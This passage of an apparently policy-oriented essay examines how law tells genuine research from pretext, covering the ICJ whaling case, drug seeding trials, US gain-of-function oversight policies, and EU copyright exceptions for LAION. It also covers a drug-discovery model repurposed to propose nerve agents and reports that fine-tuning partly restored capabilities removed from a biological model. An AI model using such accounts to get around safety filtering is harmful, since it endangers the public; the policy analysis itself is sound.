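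The judges did not try to establish motive either. They said that governments often have several goals at once, and that a programme can still qualify as research if an official also hopes to keep whalers employed. But such hopes can't justify any of the killing, because "the research objectives alone must be sufficient to justify the programme". Japan could sell the meat to pay for the research, but it could not kill extra whales to raise money.

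This handles mixed motives more neatly than either reading of "solely" in the American drug cases, because nobody has to find out which motive came first. It also works for the hospital that sorts its referrals with an AI model and writes a paper about the errors. If 2,000 referrals are enough to measure the errors and the hospital sorts 40,000 a year, research accounts for only one in twenty of them.

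### Why 850 whales?

The judges agreed that Japan had to kill some whales to get some of the data, since researchers can't examine the organs or stomach contents of a living whale. But Japan had more than doubled the target for minke whales, from 400 to 850, and the judges expected it to have considered satellite tags, small tissue samples and other alternatives first. When one of them asked what analysis Japan had done, it cited two documents. One was a single page from 1997 summarising a disagreement among scientists. The other was an unpublished 2007 paper about the earlier programme, dated two years after JARPA II began. The paper noted that whale research is expensive and called lethal methods that could recover the cost "more desirable".

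Much of the case turned on the number 850. How many whales a study needs depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect, how quickly, and how accurately. Japan's research plan included calculations for the share of mature female minke whales that are pregnant. If 90% are pregnant at the start, these are the numbers of whales required each year to detect a decline:

| Yearly decline to detect | Whales a year in a six-year study | Whales a year in a twelve-year study |
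|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

A longer study needs fewer whales because a trend has more time to build up. To detect a decline of 1.5% a year, Japan would need to kill a total of 3,978 whales over six years, but only 1,044 over twelve. Its researchers chose six years and aimed to detect a yearly decline of between 1% and 1.5%.

The judges said they couldn't tell whether one of these choices was scientifically better than another, but they wanted to know why Japan had made them. The plan gave some explanation for only one of the six measurements behind the total, the age at which whales mature. The unexplained choices for the other five kept leading to about 850 whales a year, which supported Australia's claim that Japan had started with the number and worked backwards. Japan gave several reasons for the six-year period and withdrew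 one during the hearings. Japan's own expert, the Norwegian professor Lars Walløe, called the period "arbitrary", although he thought the total was about right.

The plans for fin and humpback whales were worse. Japan used a twelve-year period for them, though it was supposed to be comparing them with minke whales and reviewing the programme every six years. Its scientists had calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a particular change in the age of maturity, but Japan set the target at 50. The main ship couldn't haul the larger fin whales aboard, so the sample wouldn't have been random. Japan's main reason for killing more minke whales was to compare the species, but the programme was badly designed for that.

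### What Japan actually caught

Japan reached its target for minke whales only in the first season, when it killed 853. It killed about 450 a year on average, and 103 in 2012–13. Over the first seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks.

Japan attributed its small catches to a request from the IWC's chair to spare the humpbacks, a fire on its main ship, and activists who had rammed its vessels and thrown bottles of acid at them. The judges found it plausible that sabotage had reduced some catches, but noted that Japan had caught only 505 and 551 minke whales in the two seasons before the sabotage it cited.

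The shortfall hurt Japan mostly because of how Japan responded. It kept the same aims and targets every year, and told the Court that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the study ran longer or accepted less accuracy. That was probably true, but it made Japan's need for permission to kill 850 whales hard to explain.

Three smaller points also counted against the programme. It had no end date, although the IWC's guidelines called for a time frame with intermediate targets. Japan gave little evidence of cooperation with other research institutions, and what it gave concerned the earlier programme. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could name only two peer-reviewed papers from it. Together they used data from nine whales, and neither related to the programme's stated aims.

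Japan won on one issue. The treaty's rules require a government to send its research plan to the IWC's Scientific Committee before issuing permits, and the judges found by thirteen votes to three that Japan had done so. But submitting the plan didn't save the programme, and may even have helped Australia, because the plan contained the figures that Japan couldn't explain.

The judges ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more for JARPA II. They never decided whether the hunt was commercial. The judges held that the bans cover all whaling outside the research exception, apart from subsistence whaling by aboriginal peoples, so Australia didn't have to prove that Japan was whaling for profit. An AI developer could likewise write a licence that requires a separate agreement for every use outside the research permission. The developer would then not need to show that an unauthorised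 user was running a business.

### Four judges disagreed

Judge Abraham (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham*, objected that "for purposes of" refers to what someone is really trying to do, so the majority could not ignore intentions. He thought the majority had in effect accused Japan of bad faith without solid evidence, while claiming not to. "Doubts are not proof", he wrote, and a flawed method doesn't make a programme unscientific or commercial. A project that publishes little or has no end date may simply be weak research.

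That last point is serious because a licence or law that applied the majority's test carelessly could penalise a bad researcher as if she were a fraud. But Abraham would also have compared the programme's methods with its aims, and would have ruled against Japan if the methods were manifestly unsuited to the aims or the number of whales was manifestly excessive. He wanted a higher threshold, with the burden on Australia to meet it.

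The burden of proof probably mattered more than the wording of the test. The majority expected Japan, which had granted the permits, to explain the objective basis for them, and counted missing explanations against it. A reply in Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, concedes that the Court could have explained why it put the burden there. But the choice made practical sense, because only Japan knew how it had arrived at 850. If Australia had borne the burden, a government could have protected a programme by keeping poor records.

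Two other dissenters doubted that judges should examine the design of research at all. Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, wrote that a scientific review of the programme was not the Court's function. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the opinions, Judge Owada agreed, and thought a programme needed only coherent reasoning and the support of respectable scientists, even if they were a minority. Judge Bennouna instead argued that, because the bans cover commercial whaling, the majority had to show that Japan was whaling commercially, and he saw no profit motive.

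Judge Keith, who voted with the majority, gave perhaps the best reply to the first complaint. He asked only whether the record contained coherent scientific reasoning for the central decisions, since a judge can see that a number was never explained without knowing the right number. He found that Japan had given those decisions little or no real consideration.

### A better plan

In the next Antarctic season, Japan sent an expedition that killed no whales. In November 2014 it published a new plan, NEWREP-A, to kill 333 minke whales a year for twelve years and no fin whales or humpbacks. An official said the plan followed suggestions in the ruling, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan whale quota*. This time the basis for the number was public, in an appendix to the Institute of Cetacean Research's *Research Plan for New Scientific Whale Research Program* that calculates the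 sample size needed to detect changes in the age at which whales mature.

In April 2015 an IWC expert panel said that the proposal didn't demonstrate a need to kill whales, and in June the IWC's Scientific Committee failed to reach a consensus. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Result of the International Whaling Commission’s Scientific Committee (SC) review* (2015) emphasises that the committee saw "substantial progress" on several of the panel's recommendations.

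No court tested the new plan. By October 2015 Japan had withdrawn disputes about whaling from the Court's jurisdiction, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015). National Geographic's *Japan Kills 200 Pregnant Minke Whales* (2016) reported that Japanese ships killed 333 minke whales that winter, exactly the target, and that more than 200 were pregnant. The Institute of Cetacean Research describes the programme's main aim as preparing for "future sustainable commercial whaling". The programme ended early, after the 2018–19 season, because Japan left the IWC. Japan has since hunted whales commercially in its own waters.

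The judges had accepted that research may be done to prepare for commercial whaling, much as American law lets a drug company run tests so that it can sell a drug later. If Japan really needed 333 whales a year to answer its questions, the new programme might have passed.

### Marketing run as a study

Drug companies have sometimes run trials mainly to sell a drug. In a seeding trial, a company recruits many doctors as investigators and has each try its drug on a few patients. The company hopes the doctors will get used to the drug and keep prescribing it.

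Parke-Davis ran the STEPS trial of its epilepsy drug Neurontin in the 1990s. It was supposed to study how well patients tolerated the drug as doctors raised the dose. Samuel Krumholz, David Egilman and Joseph Ross reviewed internal company documents and described the trial in the Archives of Internal Medicine in 2011. Parke-Davis had recruited 772 doctors, many with little or no experience of running trials, and 2,759 patients. The trial had no comparison group, and everyone knew which drug the patients were taking.

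The whaling judges' question is useful here. With fewer than four patients per doctor, the trial was an inefficient way to learn about Neurontin. At 50 patients each, 56 clinics could have enrolled every patient, and training 56 is much easier than training 772. Clinics can't always find 50 suitable patients, so a real study might need a few hundred doctors. The trial also had no comparison group, so researchers would struggle to tell the drug's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. The design makes much more sense if the aim was to reach doctors.

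Merck's ADVANTAGE trial, which began in 1999, is harder to catch this way. It compared the painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in about 5,500 people with osteoarthritis to see which was easier on the stomach. Merck assigned patients to the drugs at random, and neither patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. The Annals of Internal Medicine, a respected journal, published the results in 2003.

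Five years later the same journal published a review of Merck's internal documents by Kevin Hill, Ross, Egilman and Harlan Krumholz. The documents, which had come out in lawsuits over Vioxx, showed that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial to meet a marketing objective and had handled the scientific data. About 600 doctors took part. Merck hid the marketing purpose from them, the patients and the ethics boards that approved the trial.

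### "For research use only"

Regulators face a simpler version of the problem when a seller labels a product as research. In the United States, makers of laboratory tests can sell products still in the research phase without the usual approval if they label them for research use only and not for diagnosis. Hospital laboratories could buy the same products and use them on patients.

In 2013 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained that it judges a product's intended use by how the company sells it as well as by its label. Evidence that a company intends a kit for diagnosing patients includes advertising it for that purpose, providing instructions for interpreting a patient's result, and helping to set up the kit for clinical work.

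The FDA took the same approach in December 2024, in warning letters to several online sellers of semaglutide, tirzepatide and similar compounds, the active ingredients of popular weight-loss injections. The sellers described their products as being for research and not for human consumption, but their websites also told buyers how much weight they could lose. The FDA concluded from the websites that the sellers were selling drugs for people to use.

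A warning letter is only the regulator's opinion, and a company can contest it. These cases are much easier than the whaling one, though, because the FDA could compare the label with the seller's own advertising and needed no experts or research plan. An AI company that released a model under a legal exemption for research while advertising it to call centres would be just as easy to catch.

### When the comparison doesn't work

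The judges in the whaling case had unusually good evidence. The treaty required a plan, Japan had published its targets, and both sides knew how many whales it had killed. The reviewers of the two drug trials had to rely on documents that companies would normally keep private, and in Merck's case they published nine years after the trial began. A developer whose licence asks for no research plan has even less evidence, because it doesn't know what the user was trying to find out.

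Users can also choose aims that would justify almost anything. Japan argued that JARPA II needed no end date because monitoring an ecosystem is continuous work, which is scientifically reasonable. It lost largely because it had set precise sample sizes for its aims and couldn't defend them. If a start-up says it wants to understand how people use its chatbot, that aim sets no limit on the number of people or years. Comparing the aim with the design reveals little unless the aim is specific enough to limit the number of users.

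Someone with the authority to see the records and act on them also has to make the comparison. The whaling case took nearly four years, and Japan resumed whaling within two years of losing, under a plan that the Court had no power to review.

Even a capable reviewer with a full record could approve a well-designed study that a company runs to increase sales. That is acceptable in some settings. For example, a developer protecting its market may not mind if a company studies a model in the hope of selling something later, as long as the study is no larger than its question requires. Merck's patients had more reason to object. They had agreed to take an experimental risk to advance medical knowledge, and Merck had misled them about why it was asking, which no sample size calculation would have revealed.

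## What if the research itself is the danger?

Japan's whalers and Merck's marketing staff gained something by calling their work research. The label brings no such advantage to some experiments in biology. Nobody doubts that they are research, but scientists need extra permission to do them because of what they might produce.

The American government normally avoids restricting research. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which later administrations have kept. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and officials who need to keep a result secret are supposed to classify it. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It excludes industrial development and work that a company keeps to itself, so the exemption depends on whether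 the results are shared.

Publishing a study can also make it dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines dual-use research as work "conducted for legitimate purposes" whose results people could use for good or harm. It becomes dual-use research of concern if someone could misapply the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, farming or national security. A legitimate purpose is part of the definition, so having one doesn't exempt a scientist from review.

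### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it in the early 2000s died. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, supported the work.

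That December a government advisory board asked the journals to leave out some of the details, though it could not require them to. The researchers agreed to pause their work, and the pause lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, unanimously on one and by 12 votes to 6 on the other. Both were published within three months.

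Supporters of gain-of-function experiments on pathogens argue that the work shows which mutations to watch for and helps vaccine makers prepare. Critics answer that safer methods can provide much of the same knowledge, and that an accident or theft could start a pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that nobody collects all the reports of laboratory accidents in one place, which makes the risk very hard to estimate.

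By the time the board met, the viruses already existed and only the papers were left to argue about. The government's first policy, issued in March 2012, moved the review earlier. Funding agencies had to look for projects that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and might have one of seven kinds of result, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. In 2014 a second policy required universities to review such work too. An administrator can easily check a virus against a list without understanding the experiment, but this list contained no coronaviruses, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

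In 2014, after some unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for certain studies of influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. NIH sent letters about affected projects to 14 institutions. The framework that ended the pause in 2017 described the work it covered instead of listing viruses. It required a special review before the government paid for work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Only the health department ever set up such a review.

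### How the 2024 policy sorted projects

The 2024 policy merged the two approaches. A project fell into Category 1 if it involved an agent on a list now much longer than the earlier 15, if scientists reasonably anticipated one of nine results (most of them similar to the old seven), and if the university or funder judged it to be dual-use research of concern. Category 2 had no list of agents. It covered work expected to produce or use an enhanced version of a pathogen that could spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill, or to revive an extinct one.

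The lead scientist made the first assessment and flagged the project in her grant application. If the agency wanted to fund it, a committee at her university checked the assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The agency then checked the committee's work. For Category 1, a senior agency official decided whether the benefits justified the risks. Category 2 projects also went to a panel of experts in the agency's parent department, and an assistant secretary or someone of similar rank made the final decision. Nobody could start the experiments in question until the agency had approved the plan.

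Much of this depended on the phrase "reasonably anticipated". A result met the standard if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it to occur "with a non-trivial likelihood". It didn't have to be the most likely result, or even as likely as not. The U.S. government's guidance gives the example of a pandemic influenza study that would most likely weaken the virus but could make it spread more easily, and says such a study needed the full Category 2 review. Results that were technically possible but highly unlikely didn't count.

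The government never put a number on "non-trivial", and the person applying the standard was usually the scientist who wanted the grant. She had to consider what her colleagues would probably say, but she didn't have to ask them. The standard also applies to each project separately. Suppose 200 laboratories each run an experiment with a one in 1,000 chance of producing a more contagious virus. Each can fairly call that result highly unlikely, but the chance that at least one of them gets it is about 18%. To address this, the policy required a laboratory with a surprising result to stop and report it, which works only if the staff notice the result.

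A project's classification could also change without any change in the experiment. According to the guidance, the original strain of the Covid-19 virus would have counted as a potential pandemic pathogen in early 2020, but not by May 2024, because by then people had vaccines, treatments and some immunity. The danger depends on such conditions, so someone has to keep repeating a hazard test.

### The order of May 2025 and what followed

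The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directing officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Two days later, NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities had to abandon the rules after a year of preparing for them.

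The 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 with no new policy, and Reason (2025) reported that critics of risky virus research feared there would never be one. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaces all the earlier policies, came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

| Policy | What brings a project in | What happens to it |
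|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | A listed agent and one of seven kinds of result | The university and the funder review it and agree a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Expected work with an enhanced pandemic pathogen | A department panel reviews it before funding |
| 2024 | Category 1: a listed agent, one of nine results and a judgement that misuse could do serious harm. Category 2: an enhanced or extinct pandemic pathogen | The funder, or for Category 2 the department too, decides whether the benefits justify the risks |
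| 2026 | Any biological agent, one of seven kinds of result and possible serious consequences for society | No federal money if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of the result; independent review if it "could potentially" have it |

The seven kinds of result are nearly the same as in 2012, but the list of agents is gone, so work on any microbe may qualify. The government also now refuses to fund work it used to review.

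Under the 2026 policy, scientists still assess their own projects first. Before applying for money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether her project meets either definition. If it might, she and a university committee of at least five experts do an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is interested, they write a full assessment for a new government-wide review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days. The agency then makes the decision. The plan that accompanies the assessment has to change the experiments so that they can't become dangerous gain-of-function research, whereas under the 2024 policy a reviewer could decide that a dangerous experiment was worth doing.

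If a project already under way appears to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The new system was not fully in place by early December 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's notice to scientists, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, keeps the projects NIH flagged in 2025 on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. There are 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the policy reposted by the Chinese news site Huxiu.

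### A hybrid virus in Boston

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid coronavirus. They had given the original strain the Omicron variant's spike protein to find out which part of the virus makes Omicron mild. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, compared with 100% for the original strain and none for Omicron.

Critics accused the team of making a virus more dangerous, and the university replied that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original. Both were right, because they were comparing the hybrid with different parents. "Gain of function" in its broad sense means any mutation that gives an organism a new or improved ability, so whether the hybrid qualifies depends on the parent chosen. The guidance to the 2024 policy later settled this by counting a hybrid of two pandemic pathogens if it could be worse than "at least one" of them. But the mice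 in the study carried a human gene, and according to the same guidance, greater harm in such mice needn't mean greater harm in people. Critics and defenders of experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology argued for years over a similar question, whether a virus has gained a function if both it and its parent can infect human cells.

The Boston dispute was also about money. The funding agency had given money to the laboratory, and an agency official told the news site STAT that the team's applications hadn't mentioned this experiment. The university said it had no duty to ask the agency because it had paid for the work with its own money and used the federal money only for tools and techniques. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health authorities had approved the study.

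If the university was right, it avoided federal review by paying for the experiment from a different account. The experiment, the laboratory and the mice would have been the same whichever account it used. Karmella Haynes, a member of the government's advisory board, said that a policy covering everyone would be ideal, but that working out how to enforce it "is beyond our charge", according to a press extract reposted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

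The 2026 policy closes some of this gap. Universities that take federal money for the life sciences must look for risky projects paid for by others and report them each year, while institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do so. Neither has to stop those projects, and the government acknowledges in the policy that a full ban would need a new law. The remaining gap is large. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that companies do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Congress does require everyone to register before possessing certain dangerous agents, whoever pays and whatever the purpose, and about 8,600 people were on the register in 2023.

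### Asking scientists to judge their own work

A scientist who describes her project as dangerous faces delay or loses the grant. The 2026 policy reduces the temptation to stay quiet by letting the review body audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Grant agreements will also link compliance to the law on defrauding the government. No AI licence has comparable provisions.

The wording of the 2026 policy makes it difficult to agree on the question an audit should answer. The government defines "has the potential" in the same words that it used for "reasonably anticipated" in 2024, but doesn't define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned work from reviewable work. ASPR's *High-Risk Life Sciences Research Oversight*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, describes the banned category as work that has "the potential" to produce one of the seven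 results. A scientist who thinks there is a 5% chance of such a result could conclude from the summary that her project is banned, but from the policy that she may apply for review. Under a footnote to the definition, readers should also weigh the help that research might give to new medicines against the possible harm, so two people could agree on what an experiment is likely to do and still disagree on whether it is dangerous gain-of-function research.

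Scientists' reactions are good evidence that wording matters. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that both sides of the old argument mostly liked the 2024 policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus for being clearer and more specific than its predecessors. He is much less sure about the new policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that officials could apply it in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert who had welcomed the 2024 rules, thinks the new policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

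The paused projects are a strong example for the critics. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. According to Huxiu, officials also stopped antibody studies that had no direct connection with pathogens. Nobody knows how many accidents the pause has prevented, and it may be none. Still, the 2012 list shows that precise rules can miss the next threat. Regulators who drop the list need to replace it with worked examples, as the 2024 guidance did, or cautious scientists will avoid whole fields while careless ones carry on.

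### Poisons from a drug-discovery model

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described an experiment in Nature Machine Intelligence. Urbina's employer, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used AI to propose new medicines, and its model normally steered away from toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on threats from new technology, the team had it look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored as dangerous, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

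The team made none of these molecules, and many might be unstable, impossible to make or less poisonous than predicted. The experiment is worrying because it showed that a small company could use an ordinary research tool to design possible chemical weapons in an afternoon, but it didn't show that anyone could make one.

The experiment would have passed most of the tests for research. Its purpose was to warn people, the researchers were qualified, and it lasted a few hours on a private computer. Only a hazard test would have caught it. But many chemical weapons experts were glad to know the result, so automatically banning whatever failed that test would have been a mistake. A review before the run could have settled how to store the list, who might see it and how much to publish.

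The American rules on dual-use biology wouldn't have required that review. They cover biological agents and toxins, and VX is a man-made chemical. They also exempt work done only on computers. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist may use software to design a new biological agent without seeking approval, unless the project involves a country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once she plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will instead set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology. The 2024 policy went slightly further by encouraging, but not requiring, universities to review models that could directly help someone design a pandemic pathogen.

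Drawing the line between designing an agent and making it is sensible, because a file can't infect anyone and a ban on risky calculations would cover a huge amount of useful work. But if a scientist publishes her design, somebody with no grant and no university committee could try to build it. That person would probably have to order synthetic DNA, and in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking Congress to require sellers to screen such orders. The government's screening rules have the same gap as its research rules, as NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

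### What biological AI models leave out

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Scientists use them to predict the effect of a mutation or design an enzyme, and the same abilities could in principle help someone alter a virus. In the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat these specialised tools, the biological data behind them and general-purpose chatbots as separate problems. This makes sense because a chatbot mostly widens access to what experts already know, while a biological model may produce something that no expert knew.

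Licences for biological models, such as AlphaFold 3's, mainly exclude commercial users, which does nothing to stop a university scientist with a dangerous project. EvolutionaryScale took a different precaution with its protein model, ESM3, removing data on viruses and toxins of concern before training the version whose weights it released. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, likewise excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, then published the weights under an ordinary open-source licence.

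This is a hazard test that the developer applies to the model before release, so no user's label can affect the result. But vaccine researchers lose the same abilities as everyone else. The loss is also not permanent, since researchers reported in 2025 that further training could restore part of what Evo 2 lacked. The research group Epoch AI looked at 375 biological models and found safeguards of any kind in only about 3%.

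General-purpose models more often come with written bans. Meta's list of prohibited uses for Llama 3.3 includes activities subject to the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, an American criminal law. The act makes it a crime to possess a biological agent "of a type or in a quantity" that a peaceful purpose, such as genuine research, doesn't reasonably justify. The judges in the whaling case applied a similar test when they compared 850 whales with Japan's stated aims. A laboratory with a few samples of a bacterium and a plan to test a vaccine can pass this test, but one with barrels of the bacterium probably can't. The quantity test is little use for AI models, since one copy of a file is as useful as a thousand. The type test still works, because a reviewer can ask whether a project needs a model with a particular ability.

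### Does dangerous work belong under a research clause?

A general permission for research assumes that the work is low-risk unless something unusual happens, such as a sale or a launch. In a clause meant to prevent harm, that assumption fails for the few projects whose results could themselves hurt people, even if the scientist is honest.

A good argument for including such work is that people who find out what a model can do are often the ones who get it fixed. Urbina's team would have had less to report if they had been forbidden to investigate. Dishonest people would also find it easiest to ignore a ban with no exception, so it would mainly affect people who follow licences. The FLUX licence already has this problem, because its rule against circumventing safeguards applies to testers too.

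Dual-use policy offers a better model than a blanket permission or a blanket ban. The general research permission would exclude a short list of dangerous results, and anyone who wanted to pursue one would need separate approval for that project. A company that hosts its model can grant an exception to one account, and some companies now vet biologists before doing so. For a developer that releases weights, the main decision comes before release, as it did for Evo 2, and the licence clause can do little more than state a rule.

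The list would have to be short and specific. "Anything that could have significant negative consequences for society" would be as hard to apply in a licence as it is in the 2026 policy, and a small developer would have no staff to answer questions about it. A list closer to Category 2 would be easier to apply. It would describe the few outcomes that matter most and give examples of what is and isn't covered.

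Biologists also make a useful distinction between measuring a danger and increasing it. Category 2 covered altering a virus to spread more easily, but usually not collecting and sequencing one. An AI developer could similarly let people test whether a model gives dangerous answers, but require approval before anyone trains it to give better ones. This distinction is less clear for models than for viruses, because a successful test can give the tester the dangerous instructions. Testing therefore needs rules about storing and reporting the results, even when it doesn't need approval.

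These terms would allow the man who tests in his spare time whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent to continue, as long as he kept the answers secure and told the developer. To train the model on weapons chemistry and see how much more dangerous it could become, he would need somebody to approve the plan, and he has no university committee to ask.

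## Can the line be drawn by who the researcher is?

People who test models in their spare time have no university committee to consult, and many rules exclude them solely because they have no university affiliation. Some AI licences offer a model only to universities and similar bodies. The European Union, New York and the largest AI companies have their own tests of a researcher's status, which differ considerably in what else they require.

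### Research organisations in European copyright law

People who build AI models usually have to copy material that belongs to others. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in text, images or other data. Article 4 lets anyone copy for this purpose unless the copyright owner has opted out. Article 3 covers scientific research and gives owners no way to opt out, but only research organisations and heritage institutions such as museums can use it.

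The directive's opening title, *General Provisions*, defines a research organisation as a university, a research institute or any other entity whose main goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. It must be not-for-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that an EU country recognises. No company with "a decisive influence" over the organisation may get preferential access to its results.

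Quintais (2025) explains in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters* that the definition of a research organisation can include hospitals that do research, and that research organisations may work with companies and use their tools. So company funding alone doesn't disqualify a laboratory.

A company breaks the condition only if it both controls the research organisation and gets preferential access to its results. A firm that pays for most of a laboratory's work but can't direct it may see the results first, and a firm that controls an institute may use the findings if everyone else gets them at the same time. The condition stops a company from keeping the findings of an institute it controls to itself, but it doesn't help the people whose work the institute copied.

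An outsider can check much of this from charters, contracts and accounts. EU rules on state subsidies contain a similar definition, and Lexxion's *Research Organisations, their Primary Objectives and their Shareholders* reports that the EU's Court of Justice treated an entity's primary goal as the key criterion. Those rules also require separate accounts for commercial activities. The vaguest part is "scientific research" itself. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more*, the phrase appears in many places in EU law, but lawmakers have never clearly defined it.

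### One photograph among 5.85 billion

The best test of the definition so far involves LAION, a German non-profit whose datasets companies have used to train image generators. Its largest dataset has 5.85 billion entries, each containing a link to an image on the web and a description of it, but not the image itself.

CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces a court summary of how LAION built its image dataset. LAION started with an American dataset of web addresses and descriptions of images. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the images and used software to check whether each one matched its description. It threw out the poor matches and published the links and descriptions of the rest. One of the downloads was a preview of a picture by Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer, from a stock photo agency's website that prohibited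 access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

In 2022 the technology writer Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "data laundering". Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had helped pay for LAION's dataset, and the generator was trained on images listed in it. Baio complained that academics and non-profits did the collecting, which the law treats leniently, while a company got the commercial benefit and avoided responsibility for how the data was gathered.

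Kneschke asked LAION to remove his pictures from its dataset. LAION's lawyers replied that it stored no pictures and billed him €887 for making an unjustified claim. He sued in Hamburg in 2023 over the copy LAION made when it downloaded his photograph to check it.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the research exception, as IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) reported. Quintais writes that the judges considered it irrelevant that companies later trained on the dataset, because LAION's work in creating it was non-commercial. Some LAION members had paid jobs with such companies, but the judges held that this didn't make the companies' activities LAION's. They also suggested that LAION would probably have lost under the general exception, since the agency had opted out. LAION's research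 status therefore seemed to decide the case.

Hamburg's higher regional court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court's press release, gives two independent reasons, one of which was the research exception. The judges held that creating the dataset was itself applied research, because it was methodical, open to checking and aimed at later knowledge. Companies could also use the dataset, but none had a decisive influence over LAION. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* adds that, according to the court, open release necessarily gives everyone access, including companies.

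LAION also won under the general exception, where an opt-out counts only if a machine can read it. The agency had written its ban in ordinary language, and the judges weren't satisfied that software could interpret it in 2021. On this reasoning, LAION would have won even if it had been a company. The research exception matters much more to a photographer whose agency now uses a machine-readable opt-out, because a research organisation may ignore that opt-out.

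The data-laundering charge is weaker in copyright law than it first looks, because LAION passed on links to the pictures. A company that wants to train on them has to download its own copies and find its own legal basis for making them, since LAION's status doesn't transfer to it. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) points out that the ruling covers only the creation of datasets and leaves open whether anyone may train on them. The company does get LAION's sorting for free, which saves it the expense of checking billions of captions.

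The charge would be stronger if a non-profit used the research exception to train a model and then published the weights, because a company could then run that model without downloading any photographs.

Several European teams seem worried about this. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) draws on interviews with people from seven projects. The partners in PLLUM, a family of Polish language models, are all research institutions and could have used the research exception, but they chose the general exception because businesses would be able to use the finished model. SOOFI, a German project, started under the research exception and switched for much the same reason. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium working across Europe's languages, assumes that the research exception covers its training but tries to respect opt-outs anyway. Drabczyk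 and Tarkowski want lawmakers to confirm that training counts under both exceptions, which would help the teams but also make Baio's complaint more accurate.

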